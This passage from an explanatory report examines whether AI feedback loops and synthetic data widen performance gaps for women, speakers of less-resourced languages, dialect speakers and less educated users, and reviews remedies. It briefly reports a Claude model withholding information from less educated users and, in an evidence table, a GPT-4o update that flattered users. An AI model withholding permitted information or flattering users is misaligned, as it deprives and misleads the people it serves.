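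After each round, the researchers gave the model unseen human biographies and asked it to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they measured how often the model classified men and women correctly. The gap score is the average of the squared differences between the rates for men and women, so a higher score means less equal treatment. They also tested the model on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark described earlier.

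| Round | Gender gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gender gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The first round fits the claim well. The gap rose in both versions, while MMLU stayed almost the same in one and fell slightly in the other. The second round also fits in the few-shot version, but the pattern breaks down after that. The few-shot gap fell almost to where it began, and the seeded gap didn't rise again until the fourth round, when MMLU had already fallen by more than eight points.

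That fall does not show that the model became fairer, because a model that is losing the ability to recognise professions has less room to treat men and women differently. Its accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. MMLU questions have four options, so a score near 25% is also what guessing would produce.

Proskurina and colleagues also cite perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a model, as evidence that standard measures fail to show the growing bias. Perplexity improved throughout, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded version. But they measured it on each round's training data, which in later rounds was the model's own writing, and a model can easily predict its own writing. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the model was still working well, and the argument that bias comes first has to rest on MMLU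 and the early rounds.

A variation on the experiment supports the claim somewhat better. The researchers restarted training from the same point each round, so that only the text passed from one round to the next. With few-shot text, the gap rose from 13.2 to 16.4 in the first round and reached 18.9 in the fifth, which looks like a bias that grows. Accuracy at recognising professions stayed around 80%, and MMLU fell only to 37%. With seeded text, the gap immediately jumped to 17.5 and then fluctuated without a clear trend, which looks more like a bias that appears and persists.

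Training on biographies can widen the gap even without synthetic text. When the original model first trained on the human-written biographies, its gap score rose from 10.3 to 13.2, about as much as in the first synthetic round. The study also covers only one small model and one kind of English text. In its main experiment, a separate measure of how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence rose and fell without any lasting increase.

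*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) suggests a less dramatic effect. It tracked gender bias through three generations of instructions written by Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, with each generation based on the one before. The bias tended towards the same level regardless of where it started, so a loop like this would increase a bias that started below that level and reduce one that started above it.

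For *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on clinical records and then on four successive generations of synthetic ones, restarting from the same base model each time. The models became more confident about synthetic text, but their perplexity on real clinical notes rose from 17 to 787. The vocabulary of the radiology reports shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports, while common diagnoses such as pneumonia remained.

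The original set had 216,307 radiology reports. If each synthetic set was close to that size, chance alone is very unlikely to have removed three findings in four rounds, so the models must have favoured common diagnoses over rare ones. The study also found that synthetic patients were increasingly likely to be middle-aged men.

Counting words would not always have revealed the problem. In a smaller experiment with eye-clinic notes, the vocabulary more than tripled because the model added irrelevant words, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%. For a patient with an uncommon type, the loss of those terms matters more than the size of the vocabulary.

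These medical chains contained no human text after the first round, which would be extremely careless in a real hospital. He and colleagues found that mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved much of the variety, but producing more synthetic text did not.

### What changes when developers keep the human data

Developers rarely throw away all their human data, and chains of models that keep it behave differently from chains that don't. In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested image classifiers by keeping the original pictures, adding generated ones, discarding the worst of those, and retraining for up to ten rounds.

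The results varied with the data and the model. On coloured digits, most measures of fairness improved slightly, even when the original colours were unevenly distributed. On small photographs of objects and animals, one classifier lost up to 20% of its accuracy, yet two of the three fairness measures improved for every classifier trained from scratch. Classifiers that had already trained on other pictures did worse, declining in both accuracy and fairness. In a third set, where objects usually appear against their typical background, classifiers came to rely less on the background.

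Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggest that each round multiplies the existing bias by a factor that depends on the data, the classifier and the quality of the generated pictures. Bias grows if the factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. They call this a conjecture, and because the factor has several adjustable parts, it could fit almost any result after the fact. The experiments also used colours and types of object as groups, not people. Still, they are good evidence that adding generated data doesn't always increase bias.

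*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) is the main reply to fears of model collapse. It compared two ways of training a chain of models, either replacing all earlier data with each model's output or adding that output to the earlier data, including the original set. In small language models trained on simple children's stories, error rose steadily when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

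They explain the difference with a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round adds some error, and the total depends on how much the new data can influence the next model. If the first model's error is 1, the totals are as follows:

| Training data in round *i* | Error added in round *i* | Total after 10 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic set only | 1 | 10 | None |
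| Newest synthetic set only, *i* times as large | 1/*i* | 2.93 | None |
| Original set plus all synthetic sets | 1/*i*² | 1.55 | 1.64 |

In the last version, the original data make up only a tenth of the total by the tenth round, and their share keeps falling towards zero, but the error never exceeds 1.64. The position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) uses results like this to argue that a shrinking share of real data on the web doesn't make collapse inevitable.

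*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It proves that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error keeps growing with each round of training. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on a mixture with one trained on the same amount of purely real data, and finds that the first stays worse. Both papers can be right, because a model's error could stay higher without continuing to grow.

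Studies of image generators disagree. Alemohammad and colleagues found that keeping a fixed set of real pictures only delayed the decline in quality or variety, while adding enough fresh real pictures in each round prevented it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly derives a minimum weight that newly collected real data must have to prevent collapse. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own test with celebrity faces, error still rose when the data accumulated, though far more slowly than when new pictures replaced old ones.

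In the face experiment with accumulated data, the generator still produced both men and women, but it no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories. Average error can therefore stay low while less common features disappear, just as an average benchmark score can hide a group's losses. None of these proofs sets a separate limit on the error for each group.

Another weakness of the story experiment is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories. The experiment shows the value of keeping the first data set, whatever its source, but not how well the method preserves the variety of human writing, because that data set had little of it.

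### Machine-translated Wikipedias

Wikipedia in small languages is the clearest case outside the laboratory. Researchers rely heavily on Wikipedia because it is free and covers more than 340 languages. If a translation program learns from a small edition, and people then use the program to write more articles for that edition, the program's mistakes can become training data for its next version.

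Much of the material for such a loop already exists. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, MIT Technology Review reported in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. The article also reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition, he began by deleting almost everything in it.

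The wider web has a similar problem. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that machine translations make up most of the translated text in less widely used languages for which translation programs exist. Sentences that appear in many languages are shorter and more predictable than others, and many seem to come from low-quality English pages published to earn advertising money. A model that learns a less widely used language from this material will therefore pick up both awkward grammar and a distorted idea of what the language's speakers write about.

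Contamination in training data can grow when a model trains on its own output. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) describes how Google researchers saw this happen with a model trained partly on its own translations. The Greenlandic data contained a small amount of Danish, and the self-training magnified it. Some African American Language had also got into the Nigerian Pidgin data, and the model's Pidgin came to contain more of it. Filtering the synthetic text greatly improved results for both languages.

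The filter made little difference for most other languages. Unlike in the earlier filter studies, removing AAL clearly benefited speakers of Pidgin. A careful developer would need to move the AAL text to the right collection instead of deleting it.

It is much less certain that the translated Wikipedia articles have harmed later models. The closest evidence comes from *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), which applied a web-text filter to every edition except the English one. The filter removed a large part of the text, including articles in the wrong language or script, repeated templates and many pages written by bots. Models trained on what remained mostly matched or outperformed models trained on everything, and the models for the lowest-quality editions improved the most. Poor pages in these editions therefore seem to make models worse, but the filter removed many kinds of bad text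 at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing machine translations.

Training on good machine translations can help. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) reviews earlier work on Arabic, Indian languages and multilingual models, which consistently found that models trained on translated text did about as well on later tasks as models trained on native text. But *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) trained small models on English translated from 24 languages and found that they were worse at predicting native English and at judging which sentences were grammatical.

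Both findings can hold, because a model may do well on a classification task without modelling natural sentences well. They also probably give too favourable a picture of the smallest languages. Translation programs work better into English than into languages with little training data, and many articles in the African editions were never corrected.

The contamination is well documented, and Google's experience shows how a model can magnify it, but nobody appears to have compared successive models in Greenlandic, Inuktitut or the four African languages trained with and without the translated articles. The "doom spiral" in the magazine's headline therefore remains a prediction about later models. People can interrupt the process, as Wehr did. In March 2026, Holwerda quoted a 404 Media report that Wikipedia editors had restricted several contributors whose employer paid them to translate articles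 with AI, after finding that the translations introduced errors.

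## Which groups are served worse, and whether the gaps are growing

If AI systems were progressively failing small groups, each new generation would leave those groups further behind. Outsiders can check this by giving old and new systems the same test, without seeing any training data. The results vary by group, and some gaps shrink by one measure while growing by another.

### One gap, three measures

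Suppose a system answers 60% of a small group's questions correctly and 90% of everyone else's. Its successor answers 85% and 97%.

| Measure | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 30 points | 12 points |
| Ratio of error rates | 40% / 10% = 4 | 15% / 3% = 5 |
| Ratio of the odds of a correct answer | 9 / 1.5 = 6 | 32.3 / 5.7 = 5.7 |

The gap has shrunk by more than half on the first measure, grown on the second, and hardly changed on the third. The first is the number of extra failures the group suffers per 100 questions, which is probably what its members notice most. The second reflects how the remaining failures are divided between groups. If the group asks 10% of all questions, its share of the wrong answers rises from 31% to 36%.

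The ratio of error rates can also affect a feedback loop. In the retention model described earlier, suppose the fraction of users who leave each round equals their error rate, and equal numbers of newcomers join from the group and from everyone else. Each population then settles at its number of arrivals per round divided by its error rate. The group's share of users falls from one in five at the older system's error rates to one in six at the newer one's, even though more of its members stay.

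OpenAI tested several models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, in English and in translation, and reported the scores in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The gaps and ratios below are calculated from those scores.

| Model | English | Yoruba | Gap | Error ratio | Swahili | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3% | 27.3% | 53.0 | 3.7 | 62.1% | 18.2 | 1.9 |
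| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 31.7% | 58.0 | 6.6 | 83.5% | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 65.8% | 29.0 | 6.6 | 86.5% | 8.3 | 2.6 |

From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, Yoruba fell further behind English on both the gap and the error ratio, while Swahili caught up on both. GPT-4o then halved the Yoruba gap but left the error ratio where it was, and Swahili slipped back a little. Comparing only the first two models could suggest that Yoruba was falling steadily further behind, but that trend did not continue on either measure with GPT-4o.

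Very low scores can also be misleading. In the same test, OpenAI recorded 6.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Amharic, far below what random guessing would earn. The model probably failed to give usable answers, so the score is a poor measure of how much science it knew.

### Less-resourced languages

Researchers call a language less-resourced, or low-resource, when little digital text exists in it. The best recent evidence of a trend comes from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026). In that study, 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026 translated English sentences into 29 other languages and back. Three AI judges then scored how much of the meaning was preserved.

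On a scale from 0 to 1, the trend for the least-resourced languages, such as Fijian and Kinyarwanda, rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the trend for the best-resourced languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap narrowed from 0.49 to 0.34. The least-resourced languages' shortfall from a perfect score, which is roughly comparable to an error rate, fell from 3.7 times that of the best-resourced languages to 3.3 times. The gap is shrinking by both measures here, and the best recent models reach about 0.74 in the least-resourced languages.

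The start of that trend is uncertain because few of the models date from before 2025. The trend also covers the whole field, so it can't show how any single company's models developed. Burkert and colleagues chose only languages with a settled written standard, which excluded languages such as Kurdish. Languages without such a standard may be improving more slowly.

Company figures show less movement at the top. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each model's score on professionally translated MMLU questions as a percentage of its score in English:

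| Language | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Hindi | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| Swahili | 89.8% | 91.1% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 79.7% | 52.7% |

An October 2025 version of *Multilingual support* lists five other Claude models, the best of which reached 78.9% in Yoruba. MultiLingual's *GPT-5* reports that the thinking version of OpenAI's GPT-5 did marginally better than the earlier o3 in Swahili and Yoruba and slightly worse in French, German and Spanish, which would narrow the gap very slightly. Anthropic still acknowledges that output quality varies by language in its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1.

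A score given as a percentage of the English score doesn't show how many more errors a model makes in the other language. If a model scores 90% in English, "80% of English" in Yoruba means a score of 72% and 2.8 times as many errors. If it scores 80% in English, the same percentage means a score of 64% and 1.8 times as many errors.

The table shows a more striking difference between models than over time. Switching from Sonnet to Haiku, the smaller model, widens the gap with English by about 2 points for Spanish speakers and 27 points for Yoruba speakers. The gap people experience therefore depends on which model they can afford, or which one their bank or clinic has chosen to save money.

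*HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. The best non-proprietary model was 21.7 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six better-resourced languages. Models also differed far more from one another in those three languages. The middle half of the models' scores spanned 8.5 points in English and 44.4 in Zulu, so a hospital that picked a model by its English results would have little idea how well it would work for Zulu-speaking patients.

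Newer commercial models still have gaps. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) compared how well five models understood material in English and in 16 other languages. All five did worse outside English, by 0.077 on average, and the gap was generally wider for languages with fewer resources. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest gap, at 0.101. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash had smaller gaps but scored lower in English, so a smaller gap did not necessarily make a model better for a given speaker.

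Some of the damage may happen after pre-training. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested six families of open models on a test where guessing would score 50%. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 scored 98.6% in the best-resourced languages and 66.7% in the least-resourced ones. Post-training lowered scores at every resource level, and by more in the less-resourced languages. A skewed criterion for scoring answers could have that effect, but so could a shortage of post-training examples in those languages. The comparison also covers only one pass through training.

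Faults in the tests account for part of the measured gaps. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) looked at mathematics, where GPT-5 appeared to lose 17.6% of its performance in French and Gemini 2.5 Pro 15.2%. These apparent losses were sometimes larger than those in Swahili or Telugu, even though French has plenty of data. The paper attributes distortions in such results to translation errors and scoring details.

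Faulty questions distort trends as well as single results. Suppose 5% of the translated questions are impossible to answer correctly, and two models are each equally good in both languages on the rest. The earlier model gets 10% wrong in English and 14.5% wrong in translation, a ratio of about 1.5. The later model gets 1% wrong in English and about 6% wrong in translation, a ratio of nearly 6. The ratio roughly quadruples even though neither model is worse in the translated language.

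### Dialects, accents and atypical speech

Speech recognition has the longest record of audits. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the speaker said. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems on more than 2,000 matched utterances. The error rate was roughly twice as high for speakers of African American Language (AAL) as for the comparison group (recounted in Mojarad and Tang, 2026, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*).

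Speech recognition has improved greatly since then. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether accent gaps had closed. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of English accents. For each dataset, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent with the highest average error rate. Averaged over the systems, the gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English.

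The gap declined significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets, and in one of those, the last few releases widened it again to about its historical average. It is fair to say that the gap isn't reliably shrinking, but these results don't rule out a moderate decline. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 or stronger to count as significant, so the test could easily have missed one.

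Metzger and colleagues also measured how much worse a system could be than an earlier one. On one set of sentences, the average increase in error rate was 14.1 points for people with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, and 2.7 points for those with a mainstream American accent. The largest single increase, 65 points, came from comparing a version of OpenAI's Whisper with MMS, a model Meta built to cover more than 1,000 languages, so no product's users experienced that jump. The averages also leave out improvements, and a group with high error rates has more room to move in both directions.

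Still, the pattern fits a gap in release testing. Of the 61 evaluations Metzger and colleagues counted in the developers' own reports, only 12 took accents into account. None of the evaluations in Meta's report on MMS did.

There is no comparable series for AAL, but Mojarad and Tang tested whether bigger models deal better with two of its features. One is shortening a consonant cluster at the end of a word, so that "test" becomes "tes'". The other is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". The researchers ran five systems on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while shortening a cluster mostly caused errors in that one word. When both occurred together, their effects were additive.

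Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. AAL speakers may therefore get better service from each generation while the same grammar still causes extra errors. The study compares AAL utterances with each other, so it can't show how the gap with White speakers has changed. More than a third of the utterances come from 1960s recordings, and today's users may not speak like the people in them.

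Other groups are sometimes served worse than AAL speakers. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes an audit in the Pacific Northwest in which error rates were lowest for White speakers, followed by speakers of AAL, Yakama English and Chicano English. In another audit the paper cites, systems did worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

The errors change people's behaviour. Mojarad and Tang cite research in which African Americans felt that speech technology was not made for them and changed how they spoke so that it would understand them. If a company later trains its system on recordings of those conversations, the recordings will contain less AAL than its customers normally speak. The system's measured error rate might even fall because customers have adapted to it.

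People with atypical speech, for instance after a stroke or because of cerebral palsy, may be served worse than any of these groups. Neither the accent tests nor the AAL study covers them, and trends for accents are a poor guide because speech disabilities vary much more from person to person. People with the same accent share many pronunciations, so a system can apply what it learns from one speaker to another. Someone whom a voice assistant hardly ever understands also has little reason to keep talking to it. This could create a sampling loop, but repeated measurements would be needed to show that it does.

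### Non-native and less educated users

People can reveal their background to a chatbot through how they write and what they say about themselves. In the study of 34 models described earlier, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens found that less fluent prompts got worse answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested the effect of what users say about themselves. Every model it examined did worse for users described as having less education or weaker English.

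Foreign users with little formal education got less accurate answers, but being foreign was much less of a disadvantage for well-educated users. The Claude model of the time also withheld information from less educated users more often.

The paper suggests that preference training is partly responsible, since raters may inadvertently reward less accurate answers that seem suited to a less educated reader. That would be the effect of a biased criterion in a single round of training. The paper also predicts a "negative cycle" in which the people who may depend most on AI get the worst information. This cycle would seriously harm people, but as described it does not change the training data, so it would not by itself make the next model worse.

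These two studies used different models and methods, so comparing their results can't show whether the problem is growing. The 2024 models are also several generations old. Rerunning the same questions with the same user descriptions on current models would take few resources and give at least two points on a trend.

### Women's use of AI

The best data on women cover their use of AI rather than how well it serves them, and the size of the gap in use between women and men depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The National Partnership for Women & Families cites an analysis of 18 studies that put women's use of generative AI 25% below men's. It also cites data showing that women's use is rising. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) compared a survey of more than 5,000 American adults with records of desktop browsing. Women were more likely than men to report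 in the survey that they had never used AI, but the browsing records showed no significant difference between women and men in whether they had ever used it.

The records did show that men who used AI spent more of their browsing time on it than women who used it, 4.6% compared with 2.9%. If equal numbers of men and women used AI and browsed for equally long, women would account for 39% of the time spent on it. That could leave women with a smaller share of the chats and ratings available for training. The Shorenstein Center presents its figures as a baseline, so they can't yet show a trend.

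Women's lower use of AI also has explanations unrelated to bad answers. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, point to lower confidence, a stronger sense of the risks, and less time to learn because of care work at home. In the Shorenstein survey, women were less likely to report training or encouragement at work, and both men and women with such support used AI more. These causes would lower women's share of the data even if AI served them perfectly, so a smaller share doesn't show that bad service drove them away.

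### Gaps that last without a loop

Scarcity of text alone can explain much of the gap between languages. In Burkert and colleagues' tests, a language's translation score correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. That accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in scores. English makes up 41% of the archive, Nepali 0.05% and Fijian about 0.0001%. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has online. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but much of the Philippine internet is in English. If these shares stay the same, the gaps can persist for years even if no model's output affects the next model's training.

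*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested models on mathematical word problems and found that a language's data resources mattered more than its distance from English. A language one standard deviation better resourced had 2.2 times the odds of a correct final answer, while one that was one standard deviation more distant had about 0.8 times the odds. Better-resourced languages already had an advantage when models picked the numbers out of the problem (1.4 times the odds), and it grew during the intermediate calculations (1.6 times). Because less-resourced languages fall further behind at each step, a developer who improved only the models' reading would fix only part of the problem.

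Balancing the training data may not be enough to close a gap. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which a speech system trained on equal amounts of each dialect still performed better on some than on others. Dialects also change. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) notes that AAL varies by region and generation, so standardized training data often miss its shifting patterns. A gap can therefore reopen if a system isn't updated as the language changes.

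Price is another barrier, because companies charge by the token and a model may need many more tokens for some languages than for others. Burkert and colleagues compared the number of tokens per character in other languages with the number in English. With Google's method of splitting text, the ratio was at most 3.4 in any language they tested, while with Mistral's and Nvidia's it was 10 to 13 for the worst-affected languages. The same text in Khmer can use about six times as many tokens with one company as with another. People who pay more for each question will probably ask fewer, regardless of how good the answers are.

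### What would prove a loop

A study that blames a feedback loop for a widening gap needs three things. It must measure the same groups over several rounds of training, trace how one round's results reached the next round's data, and compare the outcome with what happens when that route is closed. The effect of the loop is then

change in the gap with the route open − change in the gap with the route closed

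Suppose a gap grows from 12 points to 18 when a developer retrains on users' chats, but only from 12 to 16 without them. The loop accounts for two of the six points. Now suppose another gap shrinks from 30 points to 20 with the chats and from 30 to 12 without them. Every test would show progress, but the loop would still leave the gap 8 points wider than it would otherwise be. A loop could therefore be affecting less-resourced languages even though they are improving, and the persistent accent gap could have other causes.

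| Evidence | Several rounds | Route traced | Comparison without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkert and colleagues: translation | Yes, across companies | No | No |
| Metzger and colleagues: accents | Yes, across companies | No | No |
| GPT-4o update that flattered users | No | Yes, users' clicks | No |
| Los Angeles patrol trial | Yes, over 14 months | No | Partly, since both maps relied on the same crime records |
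| Taori and Hashimoto's photograph labels | Yes, 16 rounds | Yes | Partly, with fewer machine labels |

No study of a deployed system appears to meet all three conditions. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Taori and Hashimoto's experiment concerned gender. Roe and colleagues' test of repeated preference training had a cleaner comparison, but the traits it amplified were unrelated to social groups.

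Some recent reports nevertheless treat the loop as established. Seo and Chung include a "self-reinforcing vicious cycle" in their theoretical framework. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (October 2026) goes further. It lists amplification through feedback, in which biased output becomes part of the next model's training data, as one of four mechanisms that it says recur wherever AI makes decisions about people.

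The examples in the report's executive summary give good reason to believe that the biases exist, but they don't show whether the gaps are growing. A lender's pricing model rated women as riskier than their repayments justified. GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety higher as a diagnosis for a woman than for a man when the real problem was a blood clot in the lung. Women were rearrested less often than men with the same criminal-justice risk score. Some of these biases could do great harm, but each example is a measurement at one point in time, and none tracks biased output into a later model.

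It isn't clear whether retraining would reduce the lender's overcharging of women or reinforce it. Women repaid better than the model predicted, so retraining it on actual repayments should shrink the overcharging. But high prices may cause some women to default, or send the most reliable borrowers to a cheaper competitor, and then the records would seem to justify the high prices. Finding out which effect is stronger would require tracking the same lender's prices and repayments through several versions of the model.

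## Ways to interrupt the loop

A remedy works only if it acts on the part of the loop that causes the harm. If the high prices charged by the lender just described were themselves causing defaults, collecting more records of women would do little. More recordings could, however, greatly improve a speech program trained on very few examples of a particular accent. Of the remedies already discussed, keeping human data limits model collapse, distributionally robust optimisation protects users who might otherwise leave, and exploration or inverse weighting makes up for outcomes that past decisions hid. Developers can also rebalance the data, learn several groups' preferences separately, constrain decisions and measure what happens between rounds.

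### Balancing each training batch

Wyllie and colleagues used their chains of classifiers and image generators to test a remedy called STAR, a form of balanced sampling. It builds each batch of training examples in five steps:

1. Set an equal quota for every combination of group and label. With two groups and two labels, a batch of 100 should contain 25 of each combination.
2. Draw a pool of examples larger than the batch. The surplus, or "reparation budget", was 25% of the batch for three data sets and 33% for the coloured house numbers.
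3. Use classifiers to assign each example a group and a label.
4. Fill the quotas from the pool as far as possible.
5. Fill any remaining places at random from the rest of the pool.

Suppose a pool of 125 pictures contains 65, 35, 15 and 10 of the four combinations. The quotas take 25, 25, 15 and 10, which leaves 25 places in the batch empty. Random draws from the 50 unused pictures fill those places, so the final batch contains about 45, 30, 15 and 10. An ordinary random batch would contain about 52, 28, 12 and 8.

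In one round, the rarest combination rises only from 8% to 10%. The pool is a quarter larger than the batch, so on average no combination's share can grow by more than a quarter per round. But the gains can compound, just as the losses do under the repeated quality filter. If each generator reproduced the mix of its training batches exactly, the rarest combination would reach 24.4% after five rounds.

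In the classifier chains, STAR reduced unfairness on three of the four data sets. It narrowed the gaps between groups in how often they received the favourable prediction and in their error rates. On coloured digits, however, the error-rate gap began to grow after round 15, while the gap in favourable predictions kept shrinking. STAR pushes both groups towards equal numbers of favourable labels, but errors are measured against the original labels, which favoured the larger group. A classifier that moves towards STAR's target is therefore counted as making more errors.

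STAR did not make the classifiers fairer on FairFace, the collection of faces balanced by race. The first generator produced too few faces of most races, and a sampling method can only select from the pictures it is given. Even when a group does appear, it may be so rare that the developer can't generate enough pictures to fill its share of a batch. FairFace has 28 combinations of race, age and gender, so each should fill 3.6% of a batch. If one makes up 0.5% of the generator's output, the developer needs a pool about seven times the size of the batch.

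The results for chained generators were more mixed. Balancing the generators' batches preserved the groups better than balancing only the classifiers' batches, and it made the classifiers fairer but less accurate on coloured digits and celebrity faces. On house numbers, the groups were more balanced but the predictions were no fairer. Oversampling is also risky because it puts the same rare examples through more rounds of copying and mislabelling. STAR helped the classifier chains much less when half the data was real, because the real data had already slowed the damage.

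### Who chooses the mix?

STAR is based on algorithmic reparation, an idea Wyllie and colleagues take from a 2021 article by Davis, Williams and Yang. Conventional fairness methods try to equalise a measure such as accuracy or approval rates. Reparation starts from the harm done by past discrimination, and may deliberately give the affected people more than an equal share. In predictive policing, it could mean giving less weight to the records of over-policed communities, requiring stronger evidence before a program flags one of their members, or scrapping the program.

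STAR captures only a small part of this. Wyllie and colleagues chose equal quotas because they had no particular application in mind, and they acknowledge that no target mix is neutral. They describe their results as improvements in fairness measures and do not claim to have achieved justice.

STAR balances labels as well as groups, so if 2% of each group has a disease, it would aim for batches in which half of each group has it. A program trained on those batches would greatly overestimate everyone's risk unless the developer corrected its scores afterwards. Equal quotas also give a group of ten thousand people as much weight as a group of ten million, but proportional quotas would leave small groups with few examples.

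These problems are a good reason to publish the target mix and give the groups concerned a say in it, but not to leave the data alone. An unadjusted data set also has a mix, which earlier filters, departures and decisions may have produced without anybody choosing it.

### Data and filters checked by speakers

Community-led collection gives a group's members control over what to record, who checks the labels and who may use the data. It can supply new examples, which the FairFace generator lacked. One argument for it is that relatively few examples may be enough, such as the roughly 1,000 answers from English learners in Guo and colleagues' study.

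That study concerned a narrow grading task, and small collections won't do as much for pre-training. A million tokens is less than a ten-millionth of a 15-trillion-token collection. The same material would be much more useful in post-training or as a test set. Speakers also need time and pay to produce and check it. Wyllie and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from archivists, who record where each item came from. Such records would also help later developers separate human text from model output.

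Speakers can also help to test quality filters. They could confirm that a set of documents is in their dialect and match it with documents in the standard variety on the same subjects and of the same length. The developer could then run the filter on both sets. If the filter keeps 60% of the dialect documents and 80% of the standard ones, the ratio *r* from the earlier filter example is 0.75. The developer could then lower the cut-off for the dialect until *r* reaches 1, or add good dialect pages to the filter's training examples.

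Adding examples is probably safer than setting a separate cut-off, which works only if a program can recognise the dialect. In Deas and colleagues' study, the classifier that labelled web pages as African American Language (AAL) was often wrong. Lowering the cut-off for pages it labelled as AAL would raise the apparent share of AAL while adding little that AAL speakers wrote.

### Reward models for more than one group

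A standard reward model merges all raters' choices into one score. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts raters into groups, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the chatbot to maximise the result for whichever group is worst off:

maximise the smallest value, across groups, of: average reward for the group − β × KL(new model, reference model)

In the earlier example of 80 users who want answer A and 20 who want B, always giving A satisfies 80 people. If each group's reward is the chance that it gets the answer it likes, the max-min rule gives each answer half the time. This satisfies 40 of the majority and 10 of the minority, 30 fewer people in total than always giving A. If there is also an answer C that 70% of each group would accept, the max-min rule chooses C and satisfies 70 people, while a rule based on the average still chooses A. The max-min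 rule is therefore most attractive when a decent compromise exists.

Identifying the worst-off group also requires comparing rewards between groups. In the Bradley-Terry formula, only the gap between two scores matters, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it could change which group looks worst off. Developers first need to put the groups' scores on a common scale, and the preference comparisons don't determine that scale.

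Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found another weakness in MaxMin-RLHF. It served a minority poorly when that group supplied less than about 20% of the comparisons, because the group's reward model had too little data to learn from. Their alternative, also called SharedRep-RLHF, first learns a set of traits, such as brevity or correctness, from everyone's comparisons, and then learns how much each group values each trait. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, MaxMin-RLHF must learn that group's whole reward model from those 100, while SharedRep-RLHF learns the traits from all 10,000 and needs the 100 mainly to weight them.

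The table shows how well each method's answers matched the minority's preferences (higher is better).

| Minority's share of comparisons | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
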